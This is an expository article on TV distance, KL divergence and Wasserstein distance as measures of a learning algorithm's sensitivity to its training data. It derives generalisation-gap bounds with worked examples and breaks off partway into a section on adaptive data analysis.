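# Total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance as measures of a learning algorithm's sensitivity to its training data

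## Learning algorithms as random maps, and three ways to compare their outputs

A machine-learning algorithm takes a set of examples, the training data, and returns a model, such as a rule that labels photographs. The model usually does somewhat worse on examples outside the training data, and generalisation theory tries to bound how much worse. One approach starts from the algorithm's sensitivity to its training data. If replacing any single training example would barely change the model, then the model's score on the training data should be a fair guide to its score on other examples.

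*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) traces the idea to work by Devroye, Rogers and Wagner in the 1970s. A rival approach, VC theory, measures the richness of the whole set of models that an algorithm searches. It does not help with nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a new case by the most similar training examples and can produce arbitrarily complicated rules. But each training example affects only the predictions for cases close to it, so the method is very insensitive to changes in its training data, and Rogers and Wagner used this insensitivity to bound its error.

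Bousquet and Elisseeff extended the approach to a large class of algorithms, but only deterministic ones, which always return the same model from the same data. Many algorithms make random choices, and for them "almost unchanged" has to mean that two probability distributions are close. The three common measures of closeness are total variation distance, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance. They can give very different values for the same algorithm.

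### From a dataset to a distribution over models

Let D be the unknown distribution of examples, and let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a dataset of n independent draws from D. A loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly a model w does on an example z, and is zero when the result is perfect.

Neural network training starts from random parameter values, runs through the examples in a shuffled order, and sometimes includes deliberately added noise. Two runs on the same dataset S therefore produce different models. Over many runs on S, each model comes up with some frequency, and these frequencies make up the *output distribution*, written A(S). The algorithm is thus a map from datasets to probability distributions. The standard name for such a map is a Markov kernel, the term used in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024). *Geometry and Stability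 of Supervised Learning Problems* (Mémoli, Vose and Williamson, 2024) describes Markov kernels as a way to represent functions with random output.

Suppose the data are three numbers, and the algorithm's output, the "model", is their average plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. For the dataset {2, 4, 6}, the output distribution is a bell curve centred on 4. Replacing the 6 with a 9 moves the centre to 5.

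Two datasets are *neighbouring datasets* if they have the same size and differ in exactly one example, as {2, 4, 6} and {2, 4, 9} do. Some authors remove an example instead of replacing it. The choice matters little because, as Bousquet and Elisseeff point out, if removing any one example changes the loss by at most β, then replacing one changes it by at most 2β. An algorithm has *algorithmic smoothness* if a small change in the training data, such as replacing one example, causes only a small change in the output distribution.

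The quantity that all this should help to control is the *generalisation gap*, a model's expected loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data:

gap(w, S) = E[ℓ(w, Z)] − (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ), where Z is a fresh draw from D.

A classifier that errs on 2 per cent of its training examples and 9 per cent of new ones has a gap of 7 percentage points. We can compute the training loss, but not the expected loss on new examples, because D is unknown. Adding an upper bound on the gap to the training loss gives an upper bound on the expected loss on new examples.

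### The three measures, on two coins

Suppose an algorithm can return only two models, called heads and tails. On one dataset it returns heads with probability 0.5, and on a neighbouring dataset with probability 0.6. Call these output distributions P and Q.

The *total variation (TV) distance* is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|

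The sum runs over all models w and becomes an integral when the models form a continuum. For the coins, the event "heads" gives the largest difference, 0.1, and the sum gives the same value, ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. TV always lies between 0 and 1. It also determines how well an observer can guess which dataset the algorithm was trained on. If a fair toss picks one of the two datasets and the observer sees the output of a single run, the best guessing strategy fails with probability ½(1 − TV). This is 0.45 for the coins, so seeing one output raises the chance of a correct guess from 50 to 55 per cent.

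*KL divergence* is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w))

For the coins, KL(P‖Q) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives the closed form ½ ln(1/(1 − 4ε²)) for a fair coin against one with heads probability ½ + ε, and setting ε = 0.1 gives the same value. Reversing the order gives KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.0201. KL is therefore not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance.

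The asymmetry is slight for the coins, but in other cases one divergence can be finite and the other infinite. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compare a fair die with a trick die that lands only on even numbers. A run of even throws makes an observer suspect the trick die without proving anything, whereas a single 3 proves that the die is fair. The divergence of the trick die from the fair one is ln 2, and the divergence of the fair die from the trick one is infinite. The divergence is infinite whenever some outcome, however rare, is possible under the first distribution and impossible under the second.

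*Wasserstein-1 distance* needs one more ingredient, a distance d(w, w′) between individual models, such as the ordinary distance between their parameters. It also needs the idea of a *coupling*, a way of drawing from P and Q jointly so that each draw on its own still has the right distribution. Then

W₁(P, Q) = min over couplings of the average of d(w, w′)

If the heads model is at position 1 and the tails model is at position 0, tossing the two coins independently is a coupling with an average distance of 0.5, because the results differ half the time. A better coupling uses one number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first coin is heads if u is below 0.5, and the second is heads if u is below 0.6. The coins then differ only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so the average distance is 0.1, which is the minimum over all couplings. If the models were 30 units apart, the minimum would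 be 3. Mémoli and colleagues explain this minimum with a pile of soil in a garden. P is the soil as it lies, Q is the arrangement the gardener wants, and W₁ is the least work needed to turn P into Q.

By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, W₁ is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over all functions whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. TV is the same maximum taken over functions with values between 0 and 1. Since a loss is a function of the model, each distance between output distributions bounds the difference in average loss when the loss belongs to the corresponding class of functions.

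The table gives all the measures for the coins, the dice (with face numbers as positions) and the noisy average at three noise levels.

| Pair of distributions | TV | KL, first to second | KL, second to first | W₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins with heads probability 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0204 | 0.0201 | 0.1 |
| Fair die and even-only die | 0.5 | infinite | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Averages 4 and 5, no noise | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |
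| Averages 4 and 5, noise of standard deviation 1 | 0.383 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Averages 4 and 5, noise of standard deviation 10 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1 |

In the last three rows, adding noise takes TV from its maximum almost to zero and KL from infinity to 0.005, while W₁ stays at 1 because all the probability must still be moved one unit. TV and KL depend on how much the two distributions overlap, and W₁ on how far apart the models lie. If a deterministic algorithm returns two different but nearly identical models from neighbouring datasets, TV is 1 and KL is infinite, but W₁ is small. Wasserstein distance therefore suits algorithms that move through a space of parameters, such as stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks in small steps. *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses it to compare the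 output distributions that stochastic gradient descent produces from two datasets.

### Inequalities between them

Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by KL:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

For the coins, the right-hand side is 0.101 and the true TV is 0.1, so the bound is close. Canonne uses coins of this kind, with ε shrinking to zero, to prove that the constant is the best possible. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, call an algorithm TV-stable with parameter ε if its output distributions on any two neighbouring datasets are within TV distance ε, and KL-stable with parameter ε if the KL divergence between them is at most 2ε². Pinsker's inequality explains the choice of 2ε², since a KL divergence of 2ε² gives a TV bound of exactly ε, so KL-stability implies TV-stability with the same parameter.

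The trouble comes when KL is large. Toss each coin 100 times and treat the whole record as a single output. KL adds up over independent tosses, so it is now about 2.04, and Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ 1.01. That is a *vacuous bound*, one that says nothing, since TV never exceeds 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound avoids this:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q)))

For the 100 tosses, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.93. The true value is about 0.69, so the bound is loose, but it shows that the two records overlap. The bound stays below 1 for every finite KL, and for small KL it is looser than Pinsker's by a factor of at most √2. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that Pinsker's bound is tighter up to a KL of about 1.594, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that.

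Between TV and Wasserstein-1 the relation is

W₁(P, Q) ≤ diameter × TV(P, Q)

where the diameter is the largest distance between any two models. To see why, take the coupling in which the two draws coincide as often as possible. They differ with probability TV, and when they differ they are at most a diameter apart. If every two distinct models are at distance 1, the two sides are equal, and TV is simply a Wasserstein-1 distance that treats all differences between models as equally large. The inequality is useful only when the diameter is finite. The noisy average can land anywhere on the number line, so the inequality gives no information there, and in the table's last row a TV of 0.04 does sit beside a W₁ of 1.

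No comparable bounds hold in the opposite direction. A small W₁ does not force a small TV, since two deterministic outputs that differ only slightly have a small W₁ but a TV of 1. A small TV also puts no limit on KL. If coin P has heads probability 0.01 and coin Q never shows heads, TV is 0.01 and KL(P‖Q) is infinite. KL can be large even when Q's heads probability is positive. It is about 23 when that probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and grows without bound as the probability approaches zero, while TV stays close to 0.01.

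*Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) gives a smooth version of the coin example. Q is a narrow bell curve, and P is the same curve except that, with probability p, the draw comes from a much wider curve with the same centre. The TV distance is then at most p, while KL(P‖Q) is at least 1/(2√p) − 1.22 for a suitable choice of widths. If p is 0.0001, TV is at most 0.0001 and KL is above 48.

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives a reverse inequality. If Q assigns every outcome probability at least η, then KL(P‖Q) ≤ (2/η) TV². This condition is mild for a coin, but the bound is nearly useless for a learning algorithm. With N possible models, η is at most 1/N, so the factor 2/η is at least 2N, and with a continuum of models no positive η satisfies the condition.

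### Computing further on the output

The owner of a trained model often processes it further, for example by rounding the parameters to save memory, or by computing a list of predictions to publish while keeping the model private. *Post-processing* is any computation on the algorithm's output that does not use the training data again.

TV and KL never grow under post-processing. Bassily and colleagues state that a TV-stable or KL-stable algorithm remains stable with the same parameter ε after any post-processing, including a randomised one. Sorrell (2025) gives a short proof for TV in the lecture notes *Theory of Replicable ML*. Sorrell first attaches to the algorithm's output the random bits that the post-processing will use. This leaves TV unchanged, because the bits have the same distribution whichever dataset the algorithm was given. Every event about the final result is then an event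 about the output and the bits together, so its probability under the two datasets can differ by at most the TV distance.

Wasserstein distance lacks this protection, except for one kind of computation. A function is K-Lipschitz if it never places two results further apart than K times the distance between the inputs. Applying such a function to both draws of the best coupling shows that W₁ grows by a factor of at most K. Without the Lipschitz condition it can jump. Let an algorithm return the parameter 0.499 from one dataset and 0.501 from its neighbour, so that W₁ is 0.002. Round to the nearest whole number and the results are 0 and 1, with W₁ equal to 1. (TV was 1 before the rounding and is still 1 after it.)

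Sorrell describes a less artificial case. Changing one of m records moves the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by at most 1/m. Yet a learner that builds its model from a series of such averages can be highly unstable, since later steps may depend on tiny differences in earlier averages. Anyone who relies on a small Wasserstein distance therefore has to know what will happen to the model afterwards.

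### Worst-case and average sensitivity

Each of these comparisons involves one pair of neighbouring datasets, and an algorithm has many such pairs. *Worst-case sensitivity* is the largest distance over all of them, including pairs that would never occur in practice. TV-stability, KL-stability and differential privacy are all worst-case conditions, though differential privacy places a stricter requirement on the probabilities of outputs. *Average sensitivity* is the expected distance when the dataset and the replacement example are both drawn from D. Bousquet and Elisseeff used both kinds earlier, but measured the change in the loss instead of the output distribution. Their "uniform stability" takes the maximum over all datasets, and their "hypothesis stability" takes the average.

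Worst-case and average TV can differ enormously. Suppose an algorithm returns model A unless the data contain one particular record, which turns up once in a million draws, in which case it returns model B. The worst-case TV is 1, the maximum. The average TV over random neighbouring pairs is at most two in a million, because the outputs can differ only if the old or the new example is the rare record. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues argue more generally that conditions covering every possible dataset, however unlikely, are too restrictive for some situations. However, one can often prove a worst-case bound from the description of the algorithm alone, and the bound then holds for every D. An average depends on an unknown distribution, so one has to estimate it or make assumptions about it.

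In this example, averaging the KL divergence directly over pairs gives infinity, because the divergence is infinite for a small fraction of them. A definition that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues credit to Raginsky and co-workers avoids this by comparing A(S) with the blend of output distributions that results from redrawing one example from D, instead of with the output distribution for one specific replacement. The blend gives model B a probability of one in a million instead of zero, so the divergence is finite. For a dataset of moderate size, the average KL is about 0.000015.

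All the measures now have average versions. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives an average leave-one-out form of KL stability alongside the worst-case one. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) uses an expected Wasserstein-1 distance. *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) applies both KL and Wasserstein distance, averaged over random datasets, to a learner whose output is a normal distribution over model parameters.

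## How each distance bounds the generalisation gap, and what it assumes about the loss

For every algorithm and every loss with a finite average, the expected generalisation gap equals the average change in the loss on a training example when a fresh example replaces it in the training data. Algorithmic smoothness limits the gap by limiting this change. TV, KL and Wasserstein-1 all bound the change, but each needs a different assumption about the loss.

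### The replace-one identity

Take a dataset S = (z₁, …, zₙ) and one further draw z′ from D. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the neighbouring dataset with z′ in place of zᵢ, and write ℓ(A(S), z) for the average loss on z over models drawn from A(S). Since z′ played no part in training on S, the expected loss on new data is E[ℓ(A(S), z′)]. Now exchange the names zᵢ and z′. Both are independent draws from D, so the expectation keeps its value, but S becomes S⁽ⁱ⁾ and z′ becomes zᵢ:

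E[ℓ(A(S), z′)] = E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)]

Averaging over i and subtracting the expected training loss gives

expected gap = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ)]

Both losses are losses on the same example zᵢ. A model from A(S) has trained on it, and a model from A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) has not.

Suppose the labels are coin flips, and an algorithm memorises the ones in its training data and guesses the rest. Its error rate on zᵢ is 0 if zᵢ was in the training data and ½ if it was not, so the expected generalisation gap is ½. An algorithm that ignores its data has an expected gap of 0, even if its models are bad.

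*Train faster, generalize better* (2015) uses this argument to extend Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability to randomised algorithms. If the average loss on any example changes by at most ε between any two neighbouring datasets, the expected gap is at most ε. This bound is enough when only one loss matters and its change can be calculated. A distance between output distributions is useful when the loss is unknown or hard to analyse, because it covers a whole class of losses.

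### Three bounds on the same difference

When the two datasets and the example zᵢ are fixed, the loss on zᵢ is a function of the model alone, f(w) = ℓ(w, zᵢ). The difference inside the identity is the average of f under P = A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) minus its average under Q = A(S).

If the loss f lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most TV(P, Q). The difference is Σ (P(w) − Q(w)) f(w), which is largest when f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total excess of P over Q, which is the TV distance. For a loss between a and b, the bound is (b − a) TV(P, Q). *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* has a factor of 2C instead, for losses of absolute value at most C. For a loss between 0 and 1, C is 1 and the factor is 2. Subtracting ½ from the loss doesn't change the generalisation gap but lowers C to ½, so the factor becomes 1.

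TV distance gives no bound on the generalisation gap without a limit on the loss. Two output distributions at TV distance 0.001 can differ by 1,000 in average loss if one of them puts that extra 0.001 of probability on models with a loss of about a million.

The KL bound allows unbounded losses, provided that large values are rare enough. It rests on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures*, state alongside its Wasserstein counterpart:

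KL(P‖Q) = max over functions g of { E_P[g] − ln E_Q[e^g] }

A loss is *sub-Gaussian* under Q with parameter σ if ln E_Q[e^(λ(f − E_Q[f]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every number λ. A normal variable with standard deviation σ meets this condition with equality. Putting g = λ(f − E_Q[f]) into the formula gives

λ(E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + λ²σ²/2

Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(2 KL(P‖Q))/σ, gives E_P[f] − E_Q[f] ≤ √(2σ² KL(P‖Q)). The tail condition applies only to Q, the second distribution.

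The Wasserstein bound assumes that the loss is L-Lipschitz, so that two models at distance d have losses at most Ld apart. It needs no condition on the loss's range or tails. If a pair of models is drawn from the coupling of P and Q that minimises their average distance, that average is W₁(P, Q), so their losses differ on average by at most L × W₁(P, Q). By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, no smaller bound holds for every L-Lipschitz loss.

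| Distance | Assumption about the loss | Bound on the difference | Dual formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV | Between 0 and 1 | TV(P, Q) | Test functions between 0 and 1 |
| KL | Sub-Gaussian under Q with parameter σ | √(2σ² KL(P‖Q)) | Donsker–Varadhan |
| Wasserstein-1 | L-Lipschitz in the model | L × W₁(P, Q) | Kantorovich–Rubinstein |

Averaging any of these bounds over S, z′ and i gives a bound on the expected gap. It is therefore enough to limit the average distance, and a worst-case limit also works but is stronger than needed.

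Whether a loss is Lipschitz depends on how one measures the distance between models. In regression, if the loss is the distance between prediction and target, it is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, as Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and colleagues (2021) point out in *Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Wasserstein Distance*. A classifier's 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, is not Lipschitz in the parameters. For example, if a classifier labels a number positive when it exceeds a threshold w, an arbitrarily small change in w can change an example's label and raise the loss from 0 to 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Setting the distance between any two distinct models to 1 makes the loss 1-Lipschitz, but W₁ then equals TV. Alternatively, one can analyse a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the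 classifier gave to the right label.

Even when L exists, it may be hard to find. *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* compares two methods of training Bayesian neural networks and leaves L out because it is difficult to evaluate. The rest of the bound can still rank the two methods, since L is the same for both, but it does not bound either method's generalisation gap.

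### TV against KL when the loss is bounded

Every loss between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ = ½, whatever the distribution. The KL bound then becomes √(KL(P‖Q)/2), which is the right-hand side of Pinsker's inequality and so is never smaller than TV(P, Q). For the noisy average with noise of standard deviation 10, the TV bound on the change in loss is 0.040 and the KL bound is 0.050.

This comparison assumes that we know only the range of the loss. A loss that rarely varies under Q has a smaller σ. Suppose that models drawn from Q misclassify a training example once in a thousand draws. The error on that example is then sub-Gaussian with σ of about 0.27. A KL divergence of 0.005 limits the change in the error rate to 0.027, which is less than the TV bound of 0.040. Using the smaller σ requires knowing how the trained models behave on that example, whereas σ = ½ is always available.

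KL has other advantages, the most obvious being that it can give a bound when the loss is unbounded. In the earlier example, with averages 4 and 5 and noise of standard deviation s, TV gives no bound if the loss is the distance |w − z|. This loss is sub-Gaussian under either distribution with σ = s, and the KL divergence is 1/(2s²), so the KL bound is √(2s²/(2s²)) = 1 at every noise level. The Wasserstein bound is also 1. Both bounds are almost exact for an example far from the two averages, where shifting the model by one unit changes the loss by almost exactly one unit.

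KL also obeys a chain rule. The divergence between two sequences of outputs is the sum of the divergences at each step, each averaged over the earlier outputs. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) uses this rule to account for many adaptive queries. Because the bound takes the square root of the summed divergence, it is √k times as large for k equal steps as for one, whereas adding up TV distances makes it k times as large.

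Finally, KL often has a closed form. Two normal distributions with the same variance s² in every coordinate and centres a distance δ apart have KL divergence δ²/(2s²). When the variances differ, KL still has an explicit formula, but TV in general does not. *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* therefore starts from a TV bound and evaluates it through KL. The result divides by the smallest standard deviation that the method allows, which was 0.01 in the experiments, so a shift in the centre is multiplied by 100. The paper's Wasserstein bound for L-Lipschitz losses has no such division. It is L times the sum of the average shift in the centre and the average change in the standard deviations.

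### Mutual information with the whole dataset

Besides using neighbouring datasets, we can measure how much a model depends on its data by comparing A(S) with the *marginal distribution* P_W, which is the average of A(S) over the datasets that D might produce. The *mutual information* I(S;W) is the average of KL(A(S)‖P_W) over datasets S. Equivalently, it is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of data and model and the distribution they would have if they were independent.

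Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, used it to bound the expected gap. Consider the average loss of a model on a dataset. If the model came from that dataset, the expected value is the expected training loss. If the model and the dataset are independent, it is the expected loss on new data. The gap is therefore the difference between two averages of one function, under the joint distribution and under independence, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula applies. Suppose that for every fixed model the loss on a random example is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. The average of n independent losses is then sub-Gaussian with the smaller parameter σ/√n, which gives

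|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n)

For any algorithm that chooses among k models, I(S;W) is at most ln k. With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, this bounds the expected generalisation gap by 0.019.

Xu and Raginsky's bound may not shrink as n grows, even though n is in the denominator, because I(S;W) can grow with n. Suppose the KL divergence between output distributions on neighbouring datasets is at most κ. The mutual information is no larger than the sum, over the n examples, of the information the model carries about each example when the others are known. Each term is at most κ, so the mutual information is at most nκ. The n cancels, and the bound becomes √(2σ²κ), the same as the replace-one bound. For a KL-stable algorithm with parameter ε, κ is 2ε², so the expected gap is at most ε for a loss between 0 and 1.

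The bound is useless for many deterministic algorithms, because the mutual information is typically infinite when the data are continuous and the model is a deterministic function of them, such as their average. One remedy is to replace I(S;W)/n with the information about a single example, I(W;Zᵢ), take the square root and then average over i. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) explains why the resulting bound is never looser. The chain rule shows that the single-example terms add up to at most I(S;W), and Jensen's inequality shows that the average of their square roots is at most the square root of their average. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) reviews and extends a separate approach, which conditions on a larger pool of examples and measures only the information about which of them the algorithm trained on.

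### One example at a time, with TV and Wasserstein

The single-example idea works for the other distances too. Let P_{W|z} be the distribution of the model when we know that the i-th example was z and know nothing about the rest. The other n − 1 examples are random, so they act as noise, and even a deterministic algorithm has a spread-out P_{W|z}. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove two bounds, the first for an L-Lipschitz loss and the second for a loss between a and b:

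|expected gap| ≤ (L/n) Σ E[W₁(P_{W|Zᵢ}, P_W)]

|expected gap| ≤ ((b − a)/n) Σ E[TV(P_{W|Zᵢ}, P_W)]

The proof uses a second model W′, drawn from P_W independently of the data. The expected loss of W′ on Zᵢ is the expected loss on new data, and the expected loss of the actual model on Zᵢ is the training loss. For a fixed Zᵢ, these are averages of the same function over two distributions of models, so the dual formulas bound their difference. The Wasserstein version extends a bound from *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* to algorithms whose output depends on the order of their examples.

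These quantities never exceed the average replace-one sensitivity in the same distance. P_{W|z} is the average of the output distributions over datasets containing z, and P_W is the average over the same datasets with z redrawn. The distance between these two averages is at most the average distance between the paired distributions.

A simple case shows how much the choice matters. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues consider an algorithm that estimates the centre of a normal distribution by averaging n draws, with the distance between estimate and example as the loss. They derive the exact expected gap, which the table compares with the various bounds for 100 draws in one dimension with standard deviation 1.

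| Quantity | Value |
| --- | --- |
| True expected gap | 0.0080 |
| Single-example Wasserstein bound | 0.0080 |
| Single-example mutual information, σ for a random model | 0.0100 |
| Average replace-one Wasserstein bound | 0.0113 |
| Single-example mutual information, σ for a random example | 0.100 |
| Wasserstein bound comparing A(S) with P_W | 0.113 |
| Xu and Raginsky's bound | infinite |

The two mutual-information rows with finite values use the same I(W;Zᵢ), about 0.005, and differ only in σ. For a fixed model and a random example, σ is 1 because the loss varies as much as the data do. For a fixed example and a random model, σ is 0.1 because the loss varies only as much as the average of 100 draws does. With 10,000 draws, the true gap and the bound with σ taken over models are both a hundred times smaller, but the bound with σ taken over examples is only ten times smaller.

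The drawback is that P_{W|z} and P_W depend on the unknown D. One can write them down for the average of normal draws, but for a neural network one would have to estimate them by training repeatedly on fresh datasets. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues acknowledge that the Wasserstein distance is hard to characterise or estimate. A replace-one bound is looser, but one can often derive it from the training procedure alone.

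### Which bound is smallest

For a loss between 0 and 1, the averaged bounds fall into a fixed order, which Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove in a more general form:

|expected gap| ≤ average of TV(P_{W|Zᵢ}, P_W) ≤ average of √(KL(P_{W|Zᵢ}‖P_W)/2) ≤ √(I(S;W)/(2n))

The averages are over i and over the value of Zᵢ. The middle inequality is Pinsker's, and the last one follows from Jensen's inequality and the chain rule. For large divergences the paper replaces Pinsker's inequality with the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, so that one very influential example cannot make the average too large to be useful.

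Taking the examples one at a time is essential here. Comparing A(S) with P_W in TV also gives a valid bound, but that distance is usually 1 for every n when the algorithm is deterministic and the data are continuous. Xu and Raginsky's bound can be much smaller in other cases, because it divides the mutual information by n.

For unbounded losses, the Wasserstein bound is less certain to be tighter than the KL bound. By the Bobkov–Götze theorem, W₁(P, Q) ≤ √(2σ² KL(P‖Q)) for every P exactly when every 1-Lipschitz function is sub-Gaussian under Q with parameter σ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues conclude that the Wasserstein bound beats the KL bound whenever the loss is both Lipschitz and sub-Gaussian, but the theorem requires every 1-Lipschitz function to be sub-Gaussian, not only the loss.

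The difference matters when a model has parameters that barely affect the loss. For example, suppose a model has two independent, normally distributed parameters, with standard deviations 1 and 10, and the loss is 1-Lipschitz and depends only on the first. Replacing one training example shifts the second parameter's distribution by one unit and leaves the first's unchanged, so the true change in loss is zero. The Wasserstein bound is 1. The KL divergence is 0.005 and σ is 1, so the KL bound is 0.1. The KL bound is smaller because KL divergence measures the shift relative to the second parameter's standard deviation, while Wasserstein distance includes the full unit.

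If a loss is sub-Gaussian but unbounded, and not Lipschitz in any convenient distance, only KL divergence and mutual information, of these measures, give a bound.

### A TV quantity that equals the worst gap

All the results so far are inequalities, which may be loose, but in one case the bound is exact. Alabdulmohsin, in *Algorithmic Stability and Uniform Generalization*, picks one example Z at random from the training data and measures the TV distance between the joint distribution of the model and Z and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This distance, which we call the TV dependence, is 0 if the model carries no information about Z.

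The theorem bounds the expected gap by the TV dependence for every loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the training data only through the model. One loss in this class reaches the bound. It is 1 on example z if knowing the model lowers the probability that a random training example was z, and 0 otherwise. New examples incur this loss more often than training examples do, and the differences add up to exactly the TV dependence. Alabdulmohsin assumes, for simplicity, that there are countably many examples and models and that the order of the examples is irrelevant.

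If the order of the examples does matter, the exact quantity can be smaller than the single-example TV bound. Suppose the data are two fair coin tosses, and the algorithm returns the first toss with probability ½ and otherwise the opposite of the second. Its output tends to agree with the first toss and disagree with the second, so each toss has a single-example TV of 0.25. But a toss picked at random agrees with the output exactly half the time, so the TV dependence is 0 and no loss has an expected gap. Aminian and colleagues use this kind of cancellation by averaging the joint distributions over positions before measuring the distance, which gives a bound that is never worse than the single-example one.

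Alabdulmohsin illustrates the theorem with an algorithm that returns the fraction of heads among n coin tosses. For a fair coin, the TV dependence is about 1/√(2πn), or 0.040 for 100 tosses. The average replace-one TV is much larger, ½, because the algorithm is deterministic and half of all replacements change its output. The loss with the largest gap is the ordinary error count for a rule that predicts whichever side came up more often. This rule is wrong on 50 per cent of new tosses and about 46 per cent of the tosses it was based on.

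Because the bound is exact, no proof can improve on the TV dependence without using some information about the loss. Good generalisation on every bounded loss therefore requires a small TV dependence. It doesn't require small mutual information, which can be infinite while the TV dependence is tiny. The guarantee also covers losses chosen after training, as when a company releases a model and others decide what to use it for. Alabdulmohsin (2016), in *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning*, adds that a small expected gap on all bounded losses limits how often large gaps occur in individual runs, which a small expected gap on one loss does not.

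The drawback is that the loss one cares about may have a much smaller gap than the worst-case loss. For example, the fraction of heads can be scored by its squared distance from each toss, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. For 100 tosses the expected gap is 0.005, an eighth of the TV dependence. For 10,000 tosses it is 0.00005, an eightieth. The squared-loss gap falls as 1/n and the worst-case gap only as 1/√n, so knowing the loss matters more as the dataset grows.

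Worst-case TV can be even more misleading about averaged predictions. Bagging trains models on many random subsets of the data and averages their predictions. If each subset contains half of the examples, a single training run has a probability of ½ of using any given example, so the TV distance between runs with and without that example in the dataset can be as large as ½, no matter how many examples there are. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) compares the limit this TV distance implies with one from a direct analysis of the averaged prediction. For predictions between 0 and 1 and a dataset of 101 examples, the TV argument limits the squared change in the averaged prediction to 0.25. The direct analysis limits it to 0.0025, averaged over which example is removed, and this limit keeps falling as the dataset grows.

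The TV bound can be looser than necessary when an algorithm's output contains information that its predictions don't use. Suppose a program saves a copy of its training data in the same file as the model but never uses the copy to make predictions. The TV dependence of the file is close to 1, and a loss that checks whether an example appears in the copy has a generalisation gap equal to that dependence. The copy doesn't affect the error rate of the predictions. Post-processing never increases TV dependence, so one can delete the copy, or measure the dependence on the predictions alone, and the theorem then applies to every bounded loss that uses only the predictions.

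## Answering many questions from one noisy sample

A research team collects 1,000 records and uses them to answer a series of questions about the wider population. The team chooses later questions based on earlier answers, and *adaptive data analysis* is the study of this dependence. Bassily and colleagues find the same pattern when several research groups publish papers on overlapping datasets, and when the organisers of a prediction competition score many entries on the same test data. They credit the formal model of adaptive data analysis to Dwork, Feldman, Hardt, Pitassi, Reingold and Roth.

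A question is a function q that gives each record a value between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a classifier mislabels the record and 0 if it doesn't. The right answer is q(D), the expected value for a new record, and the sample average is q(S), taken over the n records. In the classifier example, q(D) − q(S) is the generalisation gap. The mechanism here answers each question with q(S) plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Its output is the *transcript*, the list of all k questions and answers. The analyst's choices are part of the learning algorithm, since the last question may concern a model built from all the earlier answers.

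### How exact averages go wrong

Suppose each record holds 99 yes/no traits and a yes/no outcome, all independent coin flips. The analyst first asks, for each trait, how often it matches the outcome. Every true answer is 0.5, and the averages over 1,000 records differ from it by about 0.013. The analyst then reverses every trait whose average was below 0.5, builds a rule that takes a majority vote of the 99 traits, and asks how often this rule predicts the outcome. The true answer is still 0.5, but the average over the sample is about 0.60, because after the reversals all 99 small errors have the same sign and add up.

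Bassily and colleagues describe an attack that produces an error of α after about α²n questions with exact answers. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* puts the error from answering k questions with exact sample averages at order √(k/n). Splitting the data into k parts and using a fresh part for each question gives the same rate, so reusing the whole sample doesn't improve the rate in the worst case. If the analyst had fixed all the questions in advance, the error would be only about √((log k)/n).

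### One answer

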